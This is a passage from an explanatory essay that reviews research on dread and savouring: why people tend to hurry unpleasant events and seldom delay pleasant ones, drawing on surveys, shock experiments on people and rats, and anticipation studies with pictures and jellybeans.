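Across the 20 events, the average rating for waiting was 18 for good events and −45 for bad ones. Most of this gap comes from how often people savour or dread rather than how strongly. Counting only the cases where people savoured a good event or dreaded a bad one, the averages were 57 for savouring and 65 for dread.

People may dread bad events more because those events matter more to them. People generally mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it (loss aversion). To check this explanation, Hardisty, Frederick and Weber offered people pairs of one good and one bad event, and kept the pairs that people were unsure about accepting, in which the good and the bad should roughly cancel out. Waiting still scored 24 for the good events and −57 for the bad ones, so loss aversion is not the whole explanation.

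Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, explain the gap by separating the experience of imagining an event from the feeling of having to wait for it. People enjoy imagining a vacation but dislike not being on it yet, so the two partly cancel out. With a root canal, they dislike both. This would help explain the sign effect, since dread makes people much less keen to postpone bad things, while savouring makes them only slightly less keen to hurry good ones. Hardisty and Weber call this a partial explanation in their working paper *Kisses vs. Shocks* (2019).

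In a study described by Big Think, researchers tested 168 undergraduates with jellybeans that tasted either pleasant or disgusting. The students somewhat enjoyed anticipating a pleasant jellybean but disliked waiting for it, and they disliked both anticipating and waiting for a disgusting one. Most chose to eat the jellybean immediately, whichever kind it was. Under Loewenstein's model, people should be especially willing to delay a brief pleasure like eating a jellybean, although few people would find one very exciting to think about.

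In another test, Hardisty and Weber offered people two ways to buy glasses. Some chose between paying $122 now and paying $142 now with a $30 rebate in a month. Others chose between paying $122 now plus $30 in a month and paying $142 now. In both cases, paying an extra $20 today makes the buyer $30 better off next month. Avoiding the future bill motivated people more than getting the future rebate did.

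Hardisty and Weber found that savouring pushes people towards delaying good events, but that impatience offsets much of this push, so what remains does little to reduce people's wish to have good things soon. The university's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *Get it over with, or procrastinate?* (2020), overstates these findings by presenting them as countering the claim that people put off good events to savour them.

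People cannot be impatient for something that has already happened, so past events offer another test. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* (Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, 2019) reports six studies with 1,077 participants, which found a stronger sign effect for future events than for past ones. The researchers linked the difference to how people felt when anticipating or remembering the events, and ruled out loss aversion and uncertainty as explanations.

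### Dread in household surveys

Most of these studies asked people about imagined outcomes. In *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, Dawson and Johnson (2026) instead inferred dread and savouring from 17 annual rounds of a British household survey, covering 13,969 people. Every year, people said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later. They also answered 12 questions about their current well-being, which gave a score from 0 to 36.

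Dawson and Johnson compared each person's well-being across years, adjusting for changes in their circumstances, including those in the following year. People scored 0.58 points lower in years when they expected to be worse off than in years when they expected no change, and 0.09 points higher when they expected to be better off. Dawson and Johnson treat the fall as dread and the rise as savouring, which makes dread about six times as strong as savouring.

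They did the same with changes that had already happened. Being worse off than a year earlier lowered well-being about twice as much as being better off raised it. If losses matter twice as much as gains after they happen, but six times as much when people anticipate them, dread itself must be about three times as powerful as savouring.

The direction of this result is fairly convincing, but the exact ratio is not. The savouring estimate is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.16. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio anywhere from under 4 to over 20. The well-being questions were designed to detect distress, and one asks about losing sleep over worry, so they may pick up dread more easily than pleasant excitement. Low mood could also make people more pessimistic about their finances. People also do not know what their finances will be in a year, so some of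 what Dawson and Johnson call dread is anxiety about uncertainty, which Loewenstein's model leaves out.

They also found that people who reacted more strongly to good prospects tended to react more strongly to bad ones. This fits Loewenstein's idea that some people are more preoccupied with the future than others, and so savour and dread it more.

### When people do put pleasures off

Some pleasures are easier to postpone than others, even if most people want most good things soon. In the survey of 20 events, people were much less eager to hurry a vacation, a restaurant meal or a kiss than a cheque or a lottery win, and they expected to enjoy waiting for them more. Kumar et al. (2014), writing about how people anticipate experiences and possessions, repeat Loewenstein's view that savouring is most likely when the pleasure is fleeting.

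The 20 events do not fit that view well. The five-day vacation was the pleasure people were least eager to have immediately, even though it lasts far longer than a kiss. A more practical explanation is that the survey defined "immediate" as today or tomorrow, and few people can leave for a vacation at a day's notice.

People may also delay a pleasure because they have more time to fit it in. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two free restaurant coupons. The table gives the median delays.

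| Time limit | First dinner | Second dinner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Four months | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Two years | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |

People with a two-year limit planned to go much later than people with no limit, even though a limit only rules out late dates and so should, if anything, make people go sooner. Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that the limit marks out a period, and people then spread the dinners across it. Savouring does not explain the difference, because an expiry date on the coupon does not make a free dinner more enjoyable to look forward to. Alternatively, people with no stated limit may have worried that the restaurant would stop accepting the coupon, while those with a two-year limit knew they could safely wait.

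## Experiments with real shocks and real rewards

To back up the results of his hypothetical shock question, Loewenstein cited two studies with real shocks: an unpublished 1962 Harvard dissertation by J. M. Carlsmith and a 1964 paper by Cook and Barnes, which he listed in his references under Barnes and Barnes. He also cited a 1959 experiment by Knapp and colleagues, in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. He thought fear might explain the choice, because rats waiting for a shock typically have a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure.

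People give up nothing by choosing the earlier of two identical shocks, so that choice shows little about how much they mind waiting. A tougher test is whether they will accept more pain to avoid the wait. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, Berns and colleagues (2006) scanned people's brains while they waited for shocks to the skin, and found that some would take a higher voltage rather than wait.

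Even when they had no decision to make, these "extreme dreaders" differed from people with milder dread in how fast activity rose in part of the pain matrix, a network of brain areas that respond to pain. The difference therefore wasn't just a by-product of making the choice. However, *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* notes that the activity may reflect attention to the expected physical response, so it may not be a direct measure of unpleasantness.

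### Fifteen minutes of shocks

In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), Story, Vlaev and colleagues studied how dread grows as the wait for pain gets longer. They gave 35 volunteers a long series of trials, each with a five-second burst of shocks to the back of the left hand. A normal burst had about two shocks. On roughly half of the trials, participants also chose between two bursts, both more severe than normal, that would come at different times in the future.

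Each option was a burst of 3 to 12 shocks, 4 to 51 trials away, so the longest wait was about 15 minutes. The later burst was worse in half of the choices, and the earlier one was worse in the rest. Participants then received the shocks they had chosen, at the time they had chosen.

Someone who cared only about the number of shocks would choose the later burst half the time. Story and colleagues excluded two people who hardly minded the shocks, and the other 33 chose the later burst only 29% of the time. These 33 took the more painful option in about a third of their choices.

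Eight of the 33 participants always chose the earlier burst, however many extra shocks it involved. Of the rest, 12 preferred earlier shocks, four preferred later ones, and seven showed no preference about timing and usually chose the smaller number of shocks. The last two preferred earlier shocks when the gap between the dates was short and later ones when it was long, as Loewenstein's model predicts.

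So most people chose to have real pain sooner, though a sizeable minority did not. The majority's choice is a little odd, because getting one burst over with brought no peace of mind when more were always coming until the session ended.

Story and colleagues then compared seven formulas for how bad a delayed burst of shocks seems, using data from the 25 people who did not always choose the earlier burst. In the table, x is the number of shocks, T is the wait, r is the rate at which people discount the pain, and α is the strength of dread. The formulas treat time as continuous. The last column shows how much worse each formula fits than the best one, on a scale that penalises extra parameters.

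| Account of waiting | How bad x shocks seem after a wait of T | Gap from best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dread grows as the shock approaches | x × [e^(−rT) + (α/r) × (1 − e^(−rT))] | 0 |
| The same, with dread discounted at rate r | x × (1 + αT) × e^(−rT) | 93 |
| The same, with dread discounted at a separate rate s | x × [e^(−rT) + α/(r − s) × (e^(−sT) − e^(−rT))] | 150 |
| Dread is constant and undiscounted | x × [e^(−rT) + αT] | 299 |
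| Any wait has a fixed cost A | x × e^(−rT) + A | 620 |
| Delay makes no difference | x | 988 |
| Discounting only | x × e^(−rT) | 1,112 |

Discounting alone did worst. Constant dread did better, but it implies that each extra trial of waiting makes a shock worse by the same amount, whereas the preference for earlier shocks levelled off once the two dates were more than about 20 trials apart. The formula that did best allows for this levelling off. If α is larger than r, a shock seems worse the longer the wait, up to a limit of α/r times as bad as an immediate one.

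Story and colleagues conclude that dread grows as the pain approaches, but their participants' choices can't establish this. The formula that best fit those choices is mathematically the same as Tannira and Bettencourt's, in which dread stays constant and people discount it along with the pain. Story and colleagues tested constant dread only without discounting. Better evidence for growing dread comes from other experiments, in which people's heart rate and skin conductance rose roughly exponentially just before an expected shock.

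They also present the result as support for Loewenstein's model. It supports his central idea, that waiting for pain is itself unpleasant, but his model discounts dread as well as pain. The second formula in the table is his formula for a brief outcome with δ equal to r. It did worse than the winning formula, although it fitted slightly better, by four points, for the two people who switched.

In a second experiment, 30 people imagined a painful dental appointment, either today or up to 237 days later. They chose the later appointment 38% of the time, and the same formula fit their choices best. Nobody switched to preferring the later date at long delays, so if the break-even date in Loewenstein's dentist example exists, it was more than 237 days away for these people.

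The preference for sooner pain levelled off at delays of about six minutes for the shocks but was still growing at delays of months for dental pain. No single rate in minutes or days fits both, and Loewenstein's δ has the same problem with the kiss and the shock. Story and colleagues suggest that dread depends on how people think about the time scale they face.

They also tested whether wording matters. In one block of choices, they described each option as a number of extra shocks above the normal two. In the other, they described the same options as a number of shocks removed from a maximum. Participants chose the earlier burst 74% of the time with the pain wording and 67% of the time with the relief wording. The relief wording therefore weakened the preference for sooner pain but did not come close to reversing it. According to the model, slower growth of dread under the relief wording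 best explained the difference. The effect appeared mainly in people who already showed dread.

### Dread or impatience

A later study by some of the same researchers used imagined pain, but it raises a problem for dread that also applies to real pain. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Social discounting of pain*, told 67 people online about a treatment to prevent dementia that required a painful injection into the bone marrow. Participants chose whether to have it this week or between four weeks and eight years later. The pain, on a ten-point scale, could differ between the two dates.

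The share of people choosing the later injection fell as the delay grew. Discounting pain cannot produce that curve. If people discounted pain by 10% a year and always chose the option that then seemed less bad, they would choose the later injection 56% of the time at a one-year delay, given the pairs that Story and colleagues used. At eight years, when pain would count for only 43% as much, they would choose it 89% of the time. Any other positive rate would also raise the share above half and keep it there.

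A negative rate would make the share fall, but Story and colleagues reject that explanation because it implies that even a tiny pain would become unbearable if delayed long enough. At a few per cent a year, this could take longer than a lifetime. The results with real shocks are a better objection, because a constant negative rate cannot explain why the preference for sooner pain levelled off.

In this study, the best-fitting formula added the same amount of dread for a given wait whether the pain was mild or severe. It beat the version in which dread grew with the pain by 487 points. This is a problem for an account based on dread, because people should dread severe pain more than mild pain. If the formula is right, a week's delay adds as much to the unpleasantness of a routine dental check-up as to that of a much more painful procedure.

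Story and colleagues therefore suggest that people may choose to have pain sooner out of a general impatience to get things done. Wanting to get a small tax bill over with may be another example.

Participants also chose between pain for themselves and pain for others. They would take on worse pain to spare the person closest to them, but they cared much less about people they were less close to. This drop was steepest among those who most wanted to get their own pain over with. Story and colleagues had expected the opposite, since getting pain over with could be a kindness to one's future self. In choices about money, though, impatient people tend to be more selfish, so the result fits impatience better than dread.

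Impatience is the most serious alternative to dread as an explanation for why people hurry pain. But the evidence for it comes from imagined injections, and the 2013 study did not test the same formula on real shocks. It tested a fixed-cost formula, which did badly but also ignored the length of the wait. The 2020 paper cites a study that favours fear, in which people with more psychopathic traits, who tend to be less fearful, were less likely to hurry a shock. Dread and impatience could easily both contribute.

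Control over timing may also matter. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, people who had to do effortful tasks on fixed dates preferred intermediate delays. When the dates were deadlines instead, participants preferred longer delays, for both effort and punishments. The paper suggests that dread depends heavily on an unpleasant event happening at a precise time that people cannot control. The preference for intermediate delays fits Baucells and Bellezza's model, which allows for time to prepare, better than Loewenstein's.

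### Rats, shocks and sugar pellets

An animal may also prefer an early shock because a late one would spoil something nice that follows. Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher (2022), in *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, give this explanation for the behaviour of rats in a T-shaped maze. Each arm led to one shock and three sugar pellets, and only the timing differed. The researchers ran three experiments with 20 to 25 rats each.

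| Experiment | First arm | Second arm | Share choosing first arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shock at 1 second, pellets at 21 | Shock at 20 seconds, pellets at 21 | 55% |
| 2 | Shock at 1 second, pellets at 2 | Shock at 20 seconds, pellets at 21 | 52% |
| 3 | Shock at 1 second, pellets at 2 | Shock at 1 second, pellets at 21 | 45% |

In Experiment 1, the pellets came at the same time in both arms, and the rats preferred the arm with the early shock. They may have dreaded waiting for the shock, or they may have preferred the longer gap between shock and food, which was 20 seconds in that arm and one second in the other. Experiment 2 kept the gap at one second in both arms, so the early-shock arm also delivered the food sooner. Dread and the earlier food should both have favored that arm, but the rats had no significant preference.

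In the third experiment, the shock came at the same time in both arms, so dread could not affect the choice. Ordinary discounting predicts that the rats would want the food sooner, yet they slightly preferred to wait for it. Zech and colleagues conclude that a shock makes food less valuable if the food comes soon afterwards.

The third experiment is good evidence for this spill-over, although the researchers thought of it only after seeing the results. The case against dread is weaker because it relies on the difference between 55% in the first experiment and 52% in the second, which is only about 1.6 standard errors. All three preferences are also small, even if two are statistically clear.

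The spill-over idea casts doubt on the 1959 rat experiment that Loewenstein cited. Those rats received their reward after the shock, so choosing the immediate shock put more time between the shock and the reward. In a 1978 experiment by Deluty, the reward came at the start of the trial, and the rats preferred the later shock. Spill-over explains both results. Alternatively, rats may be able to time an early shock more accurately and so brace for it better. A 1967 study by Renner and Specht is harder to explain by spill-over alone. Their rats preferred an early shock with early food to a late shock with late food, perhaps because the delays were long enough for them to want the food sooner.

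Spill-over probably doesn't explain the human shock experiment, where no treat followed each burst. It could still affect how people schedule unpleasant things in everyday life. Someone might move a dental appointment from Friday to Monday to protect the weekend, without dreading the wait. Zech and colleagues suggest testing the idea on people, with much longer delays than the few seconds they used with rats.

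### Waiting for something pleasant

Experiments on savouring resemble the original survey less. Much of this work began with a puzzling finding that some pigeons, given a long enough wait for food, prefer a 50% chance of it to a certainty, provided that a signal tells them early whether the food is coming. When the signal meant food, some pecked enthusiastically throughout the wait, but they were much less active when the food had been certain from the start.

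In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) explain this by adding surprise to Loewenstein's model. In their version, unexpected good news makes the wait that follows more enjoyable. A longer wait leaves more time for this extra savouring, so animals and people should be keener to get the news early. They confirmed this prediction in people, beginning with an experiment on 14 men.

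*The value of what's to come* (Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment, which used pictures that people enjoy looking at. On each trial, the 39 participants learned the chance of seeing a picture, from 5% to 95%, and how long they would have to wait, from 1 to 40 seconds. They then chose either to find out immediately whether the picture was coming or to wait without knowing. Their choice affected neither the chance nor the wait, but they preferred to find out, and more strongly when the wait was longer.

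Savouring alone would not produce this preference. Suppose that looking forward to a picture they are sure to get is worth 10 to people, and the chance of getting it is 50%. People who find out in advance savour the full 10 half of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 5. People who don't find out savour a 50% chance, which is also worth 5. In the model, only the boost from surprise breaks the tie, so the experiment tests that addition as much as savouring. A simpler explanation is that people dislike suspense, which lasts longer when the wait is longer.

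The brain scans provide some support for savouring. During the wait, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, followed the model's predicted rise and fall of anticipation more closely than it followed the expected value of the picture. Activity in the midbrain tracked surprise, and the hippocampus, which supports memory and imagining the future, appeared to link the two regions.

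Even so, these results do not show that people would pay more for a later kiss. Iigaya and colleagues neither let participants choose when to see the picture nor asked them to pay for it. The longest wait was 40 seconds, and most of the interest came from not knowing whether the picture would appear, whereas the kiss was certain.

None of these experiments reproduced the hump in the kiss data with a real, certain and fleeting pleasure. Iigaya and colleagues cited Loewenstein's hypothetical questionnaires as evidence that the value of a pleasure first rises and then falls with delay. The jellybean study came closer to a direct test, and it found no general wish to wait.
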